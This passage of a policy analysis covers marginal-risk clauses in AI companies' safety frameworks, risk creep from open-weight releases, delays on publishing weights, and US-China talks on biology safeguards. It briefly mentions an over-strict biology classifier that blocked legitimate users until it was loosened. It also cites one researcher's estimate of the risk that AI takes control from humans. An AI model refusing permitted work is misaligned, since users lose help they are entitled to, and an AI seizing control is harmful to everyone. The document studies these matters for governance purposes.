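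A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. For example, a model that scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology would be 40 points ahead of the best models of 2023 if they scored 20, 10 points ahead of the company's previous model if it scored 50, and 2 points ahead of a rival's open model if it scored 58.

The idea of marginal risk gained ground in AI during the debate over open models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should show how much danger open models added beyond that of existing technology, such as web search. They found too little research to determine this for biological weapons and other risks. Most of the clauses that would let a company relax its safeguards because of a rival's model came later.

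European transport regulators also use a baseline, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they offer is research on viruses, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several others already hold may add little risk. Those laboratories work under strict government oversight, but AI companies mostly do not.

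### The clauses on rivals' releases

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared risk with competitors' models in some way.

| Policy | When it applies | Limits on the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
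| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | Compare rivals' models and safeguards in a published report, and get approval from the board and an independent trust |
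| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | Applies to recommended levels of security |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. OpenAI said it would stay more protective than the rival because it wanted "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The company summarised the clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on that passage. OpenAI has since published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, but says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

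Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards whenever a less careful developer made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "small". Anthropic dropped that clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, it now promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, whatever other companies do.

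The rewrite also loosened Anthropic's commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The strictest measures are now recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

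The current policy also contains commitments that work in the other direction. If a rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic will also delay its own development if every competitor near the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. The promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to speed up AI research, not by their biological capabilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models, but judged that Mythos 5.2 itself had not.

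Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025, but kept a warning that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry applies them. It published another version in April 2026, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, two equally dangerous models could each escape the definition because the other exists. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in asbestos cases. A worker may have been exposed at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company can then say that its own negligence made no difference, though some courts hold all of them liable.

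### Whether anyone has used them

There is no well-documented case of a company weakening its biological safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any such change. Anthropic had rewritten its policy for a situation in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, and it wrote in July 2026 that this had not yet happened.

In biology, the companies have mostly kept or extended their safeguards. By spring 2026 a Chinese open-weight model had about the general ability of GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High, and it refused far fewer dangerous requests. OpenAI could have tried to argue that its marginal-risk clause applied, but it kept giving new models the High rating. Anthropic extended its biological protections to more of its models. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco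 (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A company may not need a clause to relax its rules, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, Mowshowitz welcomes the assessment's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. But he expects leading developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to act on a danger that their thresholds miss. If he is right, outsiders should watch what companies do at least as closely as the wording of their rules. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER fell by 15 points within weeks in 2026, and an outside test can't show whether the drop was deliberate.

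### The gpt-oss decision

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it counted what was already available as a reason to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers explain that they gave more weight than usual to how much the model would add to what malicious people could already do, because OpenAI could do little about the model after release.

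The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for misuse matched or slightly beat the best of the three Chinese models on most tests. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and statistically indistinguishable from all three on long written answers. It clearly beat them only on a test of troubleshooting experiments. In SecureBio's separate tests, it scored on average 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

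On most of OpenAI's tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and the company counted this in favour of release.

The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't train the Chinese models for misuse or give them the same tools in its own tests. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst someone could do with them. To gauge how much the models might gain from better tools or more training, they also tested a commercial research service apparently built on DeepSeek R1. SecureBio also couldn't include Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking in the baseline because they came out after it had finished its analysis.

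OpenAI had a second reason to publish. Even the version trained for misuse did worse overall on OpenAI's own tests than o3, a closed model the company had rated below High. The model therefore passed an absolute test as well as a marginal one, and OpenAI didn't have to relax any safeguard. The case doesn't show what the company would have done with a model above the threshold if a rival had already published a similar one.

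Once the weights of gpt-oss were public, it became part of the baseline other developers could use to judge marginal risk. A developer whose next model matched gpt-oss at troubleshooting could say the new model added no marginal risk, although gpt-oss had been well ahead of its rivals on that test only weeks before.

### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer follows the same rule and publishes a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology. If the best open model starts at L₀ and each release uses the full allowance d, then after n releases the best open model scores

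Lₙ = L₀ + n × d.

With a starting score of 50, six releases go like this:

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Rise over the previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 30 |

Each of the six developers can truthfully report a rise of 5 points, but the best open model's score has risen by 30. Even if specialists had agreed at the start that nobody should publish a model scoring 70, the fourth developer would have reached that score with the same 5-point rise as the first. If a rule instead allowed each release to raise the score by 10 percent, the increases would compound, and six releases would multiply the starting score by about 1.77.

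The example assumes that the releases come one after another and that each uses the whole allowance. Six models published on the same day against the same baseline would raise the best score by only 5. The rule doesn't cause the improvement, since a developer with no rule could publish a model scoring 80 straight away. But it doesn't limit the number of steps, and with at least seven Chinese developers publishing highly capable models, six steps might not take long. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned about this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

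A fixed baseline would prevent this. If every developer had to compare its model with the original score of 50, the second release would break the rule. Anthropic similarly suggests measuring a model's contribution to new weapons against a world with only the best AI of 2023. The drawback is that once someone ignores the rule and a model scoring 80 has been widely downloaded, blocking another that scores 78 adds almost no protection.

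Safeguards can erode in the same way. In the earlier worked example, a US company that only had to be more protective than its least careful rival could cut its refusal rate from 95 to 34 percent. If all US companies did so, the share of misuse that refusals stop would fall from 45 to 33 percent. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise "meaningfully" should rule this out, but OpenAI would decide what counts as meaningful.

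### Weighing the comparison with rivals

The best argument for using marginal risk as the standard is that safeguards have drawbacks, sometimes without any benefit. Hugging Face's staff couldn't get American models to analyse an attack on their company. Scientists lose useful help when a closed model declines questions that an open one answers just as well. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer falls behind because it follows rules that others don't, it also loses influence over the rules and some of its ability to do safety research.

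That case is strongest when the comparison is accurate, and a company would have trouble making an accurate one. It would have to establish what the rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and what would happen if it relaxed its own. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about six months closer to the best closed models than CAISI's did. A company that relied on DeepSeek's figures could conclude that a dangerous ability was already freely available when it wasn't. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure could bias such a judgement.

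Even an accurate comparison with a more permissive model justifies weaker safeguards only if misusers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The evidence on switching suggests the first two conditions hold for determined people but not for some others. The third is doubtful because models have different strengths. For example, the scientists' platform that sent refused requests to other models still went to some trouble to keep using Claude.

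Competition can also lead companies to strengthen their safeguards, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says the companies then almost always became more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of their own company. The effect is also strongest where companies compete for the same staff and customers, which Chinese and American laboratories do only in part.

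Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure of what a new release adds, but a poor reason to lower an existing safeguard. Lowering one makes dangerous help available to people who haven't switched to a less protected model, and it lets the next company cite a weaker rival to justify lowering its own safeguards.

### How a common minimum would change the baseline

The rules that American and Chinese AI companies set themselves could already weaken safeguards in both countries. American companies compare their models with open models, many of which are Chinese. If Moonshot applied its rule on hacking ability to biology, it could publish stronger weights each time an American company sold a stronger closed model. Those weights would then give American companies a reason to relax the safeguards on the closed model, without anyone breaking a rule.

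A common minimum would give both sides a reference point that doesn't change with each new release. For refusals, it would raise the refusal rate of the least careful developer. If Chinese models refused 70 percent of dangerous requests in the worked example, a US company relying on OpenAI's clause could go no lower than about 71 percent, and refusals would still stop 70 percent of misuse instead of 33 percent. For published weights, a shared limit on biological ability would stop a series of small increases at a level the two countries had chosen. The limit couldn't sensibly be lower than the ability of models already in circulation.

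A shared test would also give companies less room to act on guesses about rivals' safeguards. A developer claiming that a rival lacked comparable safeguards could check the claim against the test, and Anthropic could more easily tell when its promise to match a rival's better protection applied.

A minimum could do harm if the strictest companies treated it as a target. In the example, if Chinese models refused 70 percent of misuse attempts and US models still refused 95 percent, refusals would stop 75 percent of misuse. That would fall to 70 percent if US companies came down to the minimum. The loss is small on those figures, but it comes from the misusers who never switched to Chinese models, the group that US refusals stop most often. An agreement would need to state that meeting the minimum is no reason for a company to weaken safeguards that already exceed it.

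## Safeguards for capabilities that open models do not yet have

When a closed model refuses a request, the user can turn to a downloaded model only if that model can do the same task. Refusals can therefore limit misuse of capabilities that open models lack, even if they do very little to limit misuse of those that open models already have.

In the earlier worked example, where most people switched to Chinese models, cutting the US refusal rate from 95 to 33 percent reduced protection by only 12 percentage points. If only US models can do the task, everyone has to ask one of them, and the same cut reduces protection by 62 points.

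These figures are based on the assumption that US models all refuse equally often, which they don't. In BioTIER, someone who tried all four leading closed models still got answers to most of the dangerous prompts. So the weakest-link problem also applies to capabilities that open models don't yet have, but there it involves a handful of companies that can still tighten their safeguards after release.

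### Help for novices and help for experts

How much open models can do depends on the kind of help someone wants. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, identifies the most immediate danger as models that supply know-how inexperienced people lack, and the greatest longer-term concern as AI-assisted design of new or altered pathogens. Anthropic's thresholds follow a similar division, with CB-1 for novices and known weapons and CB-2 for expert work on new ones. OpenAI's High rating corresponds to CB-1.

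Anthropic has treated Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 models and has placed no model, including Mythos 5.2, in CB-2. But the CB-2 decision has become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result is uncomfortably close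 to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold because it had few original ideas, showed poor judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Mythos 5.2 saved its users more time than Opus 5.5 did. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz expects some future model to bring a sudden jump, and he isn't convinced that this kind of testing will detect it in advance.

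The best Chinese open models had probably reached OpenAI's High level by the spring of 2026, so refusals may already do little to keep novices from the help they want. No model, open or closed, can yet give expert-level help in the full CB-2 sense, if Anthropic's judgement is right and applies to its rivals' models. Mythos 5 falls somewhere between these two levels. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology, a lag nobody has measured, one should match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and February 2027.

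### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 0. An open model would gain the same ability in month 4 by Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag, or in month 8 by CAISI's longer estimate. Suppose also that developers agree to hold back the weights of any such model for six months.

| Estimate of the lag | Weights published at once | Weights held back six months |
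|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | month 4 | month 10 |
| CAISI | month 8 | month 14 |

During those six months the developer can still sell access through its own service.

One published copy is enough to end the lead, so a hold works only if every developer near the frontier observes it. If developer i reaches the ability in month Lᵢ and then waits Dᵢ months, the lead ends in month

T = min(L₁ + D₁, L₂ + D₂, …, Lₙ + Dₙ).

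Suppose three developers reach the ability in months 4, 5 and 7. If all of them wait six months before publishing, the first open release comes in month 10. If the third publishes at once, it comes in month 7, so the other two developers' six-month waits delay it by only three months. The weakest-link rule applies here too, but only to developers who can reach the ability before the first developer's wait ends.

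### What the time is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the lag between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner argues that building the best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. The hardware needed often shrinks within a couple of years from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from everyone permanently would therefore have to police smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. She concludes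 that permanent controls would be ineffective and invasive, but supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though inspectors could track a physical material, enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a necessary complement to changing what models can do.

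Toner also recommends better forecasting, which lengthens the buffer because defenders can start work as soon as they know a capability is coming. If evaluators foresee the capability F months before the first closed model has it, the buffer is F + L + D. Three months' warning would lengthen the table's buffers from 10 and 14 months to 13 and 17.

The precedent in biology is discouraging. When Toner wrote in early 2025, OpenAI had recently said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and she took this to mean that the buffer for that ability had already begun. If open models reached the same level in spring 2026, the buffer lasted a little over a year. Yet the Belfer Center still lists DNA order screening as a major gap, because US rules don't bind every private supplier.

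The proposed measures also take very different amounts of time to put in place. Suppliers could begin checking all their customers within weeks if a rule required it. The Belfer Center's proposed licences for sensitive laboratory equipment would need a law and an agency to run them, which could easily take more than ten months. Toner's list, which she offers as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert, includes stockpiles of protective equipment and of drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can buy the equipment in a year, but the drugs usually take much longer to develop. Even with emergency funding, the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A window of 10 to 14 months is therefore most useful for completing measures that governments have already designed.

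Developers can use the time before open models gain these capabilities to test their own rules. Anthropic needed about two months of public use to correct Fable 5's over-strict biology classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch on 9 June, and Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described the change on 7 August. A rule shared by companies in two countries would probably take longer to correct.

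### A delay on purpose

Anthropic used its lead deliberately in April 2026, when it decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, the only earlier model that a developer had at first withheld entirely from the public was OpenAI's GPT-2. He thought a vague fear had motivated the caution over GPT-2, whereas general access to Mythos would have caused chaos.

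Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If that holds, the organisations that got Mythos Preview in April could expect open models of similar ability between August and November, or later if Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

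This shows that a company can hold back a valuable product and give defenders a head start without waiting for a treaty, but it shows less about biology. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often help repair it, and the program's maker can send the repair to millions of computers within days. Nothing comparable exists for people, who need vaccines, masks or treatment that somebody has to make and deliver. Biological defenders also need different help from the model. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

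### What a delay might be worth

One of the few public estimates of the harm an open release could do comes from a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimated that if developers published the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if no such model were open and closed models had good safeguards.

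Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected value. Most years would bring none, and nearly all the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, which alone gives a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt says the possible death tolls have a long tail, but he doesn't show the calculation.

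He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence want to cause an epidemic. A few years without such an epidemic couldn't test the estimate, because if the added risk is a third of a percent a year, decades will most likely pass without one.

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that delaying such models by six months would save about 50,000 lives in expectation, and more if governments used the time well. It also puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, counting each life at $1 million to $10 million. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the model, would bring benefits that large.

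Yet he doesn't oppose every such release. Greenblatt worries most that future AI systems will take control from humans, which he thinks has roughly a 30 percent chance of happening. He thinks open models reduce this danger by letting outside researchers study and retrain capable systems, and by showing the public what AI can do. He puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at about 20 percent of humanity, or some 1.6 billion people. Reducing that total by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the deaths he expects from biology.

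Greenblatt's case for open release rests on his estimate of takeover risk and on the claim that open models help safety research. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish smaller models and delay releasing the largest weights, with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt says that giving safety researchers better access to closed models would also weaken his case. He describes open release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and says he won't campaign for it. He thinks developers who go ahead should at least filter virology out of the training data and push for better screening of DNA orders.

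Greenblatt also expects open release to be more clearly harmful once models can greatly speed up the development of biological weapons, and gives Anthropic's higher threshold at the time as an example of that level of capability. That makes him a surprising ally of an agreement to hold back expert-level models, given that he wouldn't push for one at the novice level.

### Whether the lead can be relied on

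The lag between closed and open models could shrink. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He still expects them to, partly because they can learn from how millions of people use them at work, and he thinks Chinese developers will run short of money first. If he is wrong and the lag shrinks, an agreed delay becomes more valuable. With a lag of one month, for example, a six-month delay would extend the window from one month to seven.

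Developers can also spread abilities faster through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese companies but is "not a panacea", and that restricting it wouldn't decide who leads. Refusing dangerous biology questions also gives some protection against distillation, because a refusal leaves no answer to copy. But refusals can't stop a rival from copying general scientific reasoning, which may matter just as much to an expert.

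Lambert's more serious objection is that bans on open models are "in practice impossible to implement". Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of customers, so if one country forbids publication, another will eventually publish. A permanent ban would therefore fail, but a temporary hold can work if it ends before the other country catches up.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so quickly that several new dangers arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. The second possibility is a problem for any threshold. A model that tests below the threshold in March could exceed it by June without any change to its weights, so developers would need to leave a margin.

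A threshold agreed in advance could also be badly chosen. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons in 2026 to focus on whether a model could replace scarce experts, Mowshowitz objected that this left out other ways a model might help. In its *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but found the testing too shallow for stronger models. If one company's staff have trouble wording a threshold, negotiators from two rival governments will have at least as much trouble.

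Part of the answer is to set more than one threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic tightened its protections on Mythos 5 without concluding that it had reached CB-2. The essay suggests setting warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. In an agreement, reaching a warning level could trigger joint testing, and only the higher threshold would trigger a hold. A warning level set too low would then lead to some unnecessary testing, which is much less harmful than banning a useful model.

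### Agreeing before anyone has the ability

An agreement on novice-level help would require Chinese developers to change products they already publish and American companies to accept that existing copies will stay in circulation. An agreement on expert-level help would start without these problems, because no company would have to withdraw a model or admit that it should not have released one, and no customers would lose anything they now use.

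Nobody can be sure which developer will reach the threshold first, so each has some reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. This incentive is limited, because American companies are more likely to reach the threshold first and mostly sell closed models. Chinese developers could fairly see a limit on releasing weights as a limit on Chinese companies in particular. The rule would be easier for them to accept if it also covered American open models and required safeguards on closed models with the same capability.

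Greenblatt thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to keep publishing weights once models were this capable. DeepSeek's conditions for future releases and Moonshot's promise on hacking are early signs that he may be right about China. If he is, an agreement would require little sacrifice from either side, but it would also change less than it seems to. It would mainly restrain exceptions, such as a developer that is running out of money and hopes a spectacular open release will attract investors.

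## What the United States and China could agree on, and how it could be checked

Defenders of coordination also argue that an agreement can be useful before anyone enforces it, because it shapes norms, the shared expectations about how responsible developers behave. In their view, regulators in both countries would have a standard to copy, developers who ignored it would look reckless, and companies elsewhere might follow it. A norm has to influence the companies that train, publish and host models, because it won't restrain someone who has already decided to misuse a downloaded model. Those companies can follow it only if they know what it requires.

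By December 2026, Chinese and American experts had agreed in writing that AI tools for biology need guardrails. Their governments had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no joint commitment on biology or open weights.

### The record so far

The most specific proposals come from "Track II" talks, in which experts meet without committing their governments. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (February 2026) grew out of such talks between NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). It calls for investment in technical guardrails against the misuse of AI in biology, and for mandatory checks on DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them. It does not mention refusals or open weights. "Guardrails" could mean refusal training, filtered data or identity checks, so the statement gives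 developers little guidance.

The Brookings essays, from a dialogue the think tank has run with Tsinghua University since 2019, come closer to proposing coordinated refusals. Kyle Chan proposes common limits on what models produce, explicitly including biology. Qi Haotian suggests that both countries begin by adopting similar guardrails for chemical and biological outputs in parallel. Another Chinese contributor, Zheng Lefeng, hopes for a minimal consensus on model safety standards and on "red lines" for the most dangerous uses. The essays discuss open-source tools only in passing.

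Official talks have moved more slowly. Zheng writes that a first meeting in Geneva in 2024 produced nothing substantive. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the summit's agenda, but neither government confirmed it.

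The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, quote Bessent as saying beforehand that he expected the talks "to cover both open and closed weight models". After the meeting, he announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, note that he didn't explain how it would work. They also recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

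Days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi said the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". A few hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

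The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the agreement but did not specify the guardrails. Bessent gave the only specific example, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how even that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

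The table covers what participants published or told reporters. Officials may have discussed more in private.

| Occasion | Participants | Biology named? | Open weights named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI–CACDA statement, February 2026 | Experts | Yes | No |
| Brookings–Tsinghua essays | Experts | Yes | Only in passing |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Governments | No | Only in unconfirmed press reports |
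| New York talks, September 2026 | Governments | No | By Bessent, beforehand |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Governments | No | No |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Governments | No | No |

The military example is the best evidence that talks like these can build a norm. The two countries' presidents agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls that agreement largely symbolic. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, the same principle now applies to all major military operations and has remained in place under a new American president. But extending it took two years, and it puts little burden on either government because neither can check whether the other complies. By contrast, a rule on refusals would require companies to change products that people use every day.

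The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a less encouraging precedent. Goldsmith argues that some governments act with impunity because the convention has no means of verification and past violations have gone unpunished. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and suggested that methods of verification should follow (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The convention already prohibits such weapons however a country develops them, so a new ban would add little unless it said what AI developers have to do.

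### What China has said about open models

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 is the most authoritative Chinese statement on open models, and many foreign commentators took it as an endorsement of publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they overlooked half of it. The first of Xi's four views on AI development favoured openness, and the second called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a Chinese AI plan of 2017, before today's language models existed.

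Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but it let them release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so its officials evidently didn't consider those models an unacceptable risk.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change their minds, because the state already monitors and identifies people online. He thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biosecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide they are too dangerous to release.

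Some Chinese institutions have already written rules that would support such a decision. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Chinese developers have kept publishing stronger models since the lab's cautious findings in 2025, so the framework is useful mainly as a starting point for talks, because it is a Chinese document that already calls for restrictions on the release of some models.

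Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but Moonshot filtered hacking material and DeepSeek set release conditions without any agreement between the governments. These steps could be signs of an emerging norm, or the companies could be trying to get ahead of Chinese regulators or reassure foreign customers.

China's government also distrusts American motives. In September 2026 its foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow AI development and warned against "fear-mongering". Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). An American proposal about open models would meet the same suspicion, especially if it came from companies that sell closed ones.

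### Cooperation that depends on the other side

The newsletter ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In contingent cooperation, each side acts only if the other does. Arms control usually works this way, because a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each country does something it wants to do anyway and lets the other see the evidence. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted in ChinaTalk, expects domestic measures to matter most for now, with at most some light coordination.

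A minimum refusal rate fits the second kind fairly well. In the earlier worked example, Chinese developers could raise the share of misuse that refusals stop from 45 to 75 percent even if American companies changed nothing. People in China would benefit too, since an epidemic would cross borders, and China would be no weaker militarily if American companies broke the agreement. The developers would lose some users who dislike refusals, but probably few of those who ask harmless questions.

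An agreement would be difficult because China would have to make most of the changes. But the United States also has weak links, such as Llama 3.3 and some of Anthropic's smaller models. American companies could strengthen the safeguards on models they still sell, and release stricter open models, before asking anything of Beijing. That would be a better way to start than telling Chinese developers to copy Claude's safeguards.

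An agreement to hold back weights needs each developer to wait on the condition that the others do too, because one early release would defeat the purpose of waiting. The developers that waited would also lose the attention and users that come from publishing first, so each would want a promise from the others beforehand. A broken promise would be obvious, because publishing a model is a public act, but by then people would have the files. The two governments would need to agree on the rule, and some penalty for breaking it, in advance.

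Qi recommends starting with small, separate measures and letting repeated practice build trust. Under that plan, the governments could agree on refusals first and on a publication rule later. But by the time they trust each other enough for the harder rule, someone may already have published a model with the abilities it was meant to cover.

Experts disagree about whether the two countries should discuss open models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want modest exchanges of technical practice that exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They think the Geneva talks stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, a co-author of the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtered training data, call open-weight models an unusually promising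 subject for cooperation in a June 2026 article in The Wire China.

The US and Chinese positions conflict less over refusals than over publishing model weights. Officials can compare how they test refusals without discussing whether China should allow open models, but agreeing on a threshold for publishing weights would require that discussion.

### Checking whether models refuse

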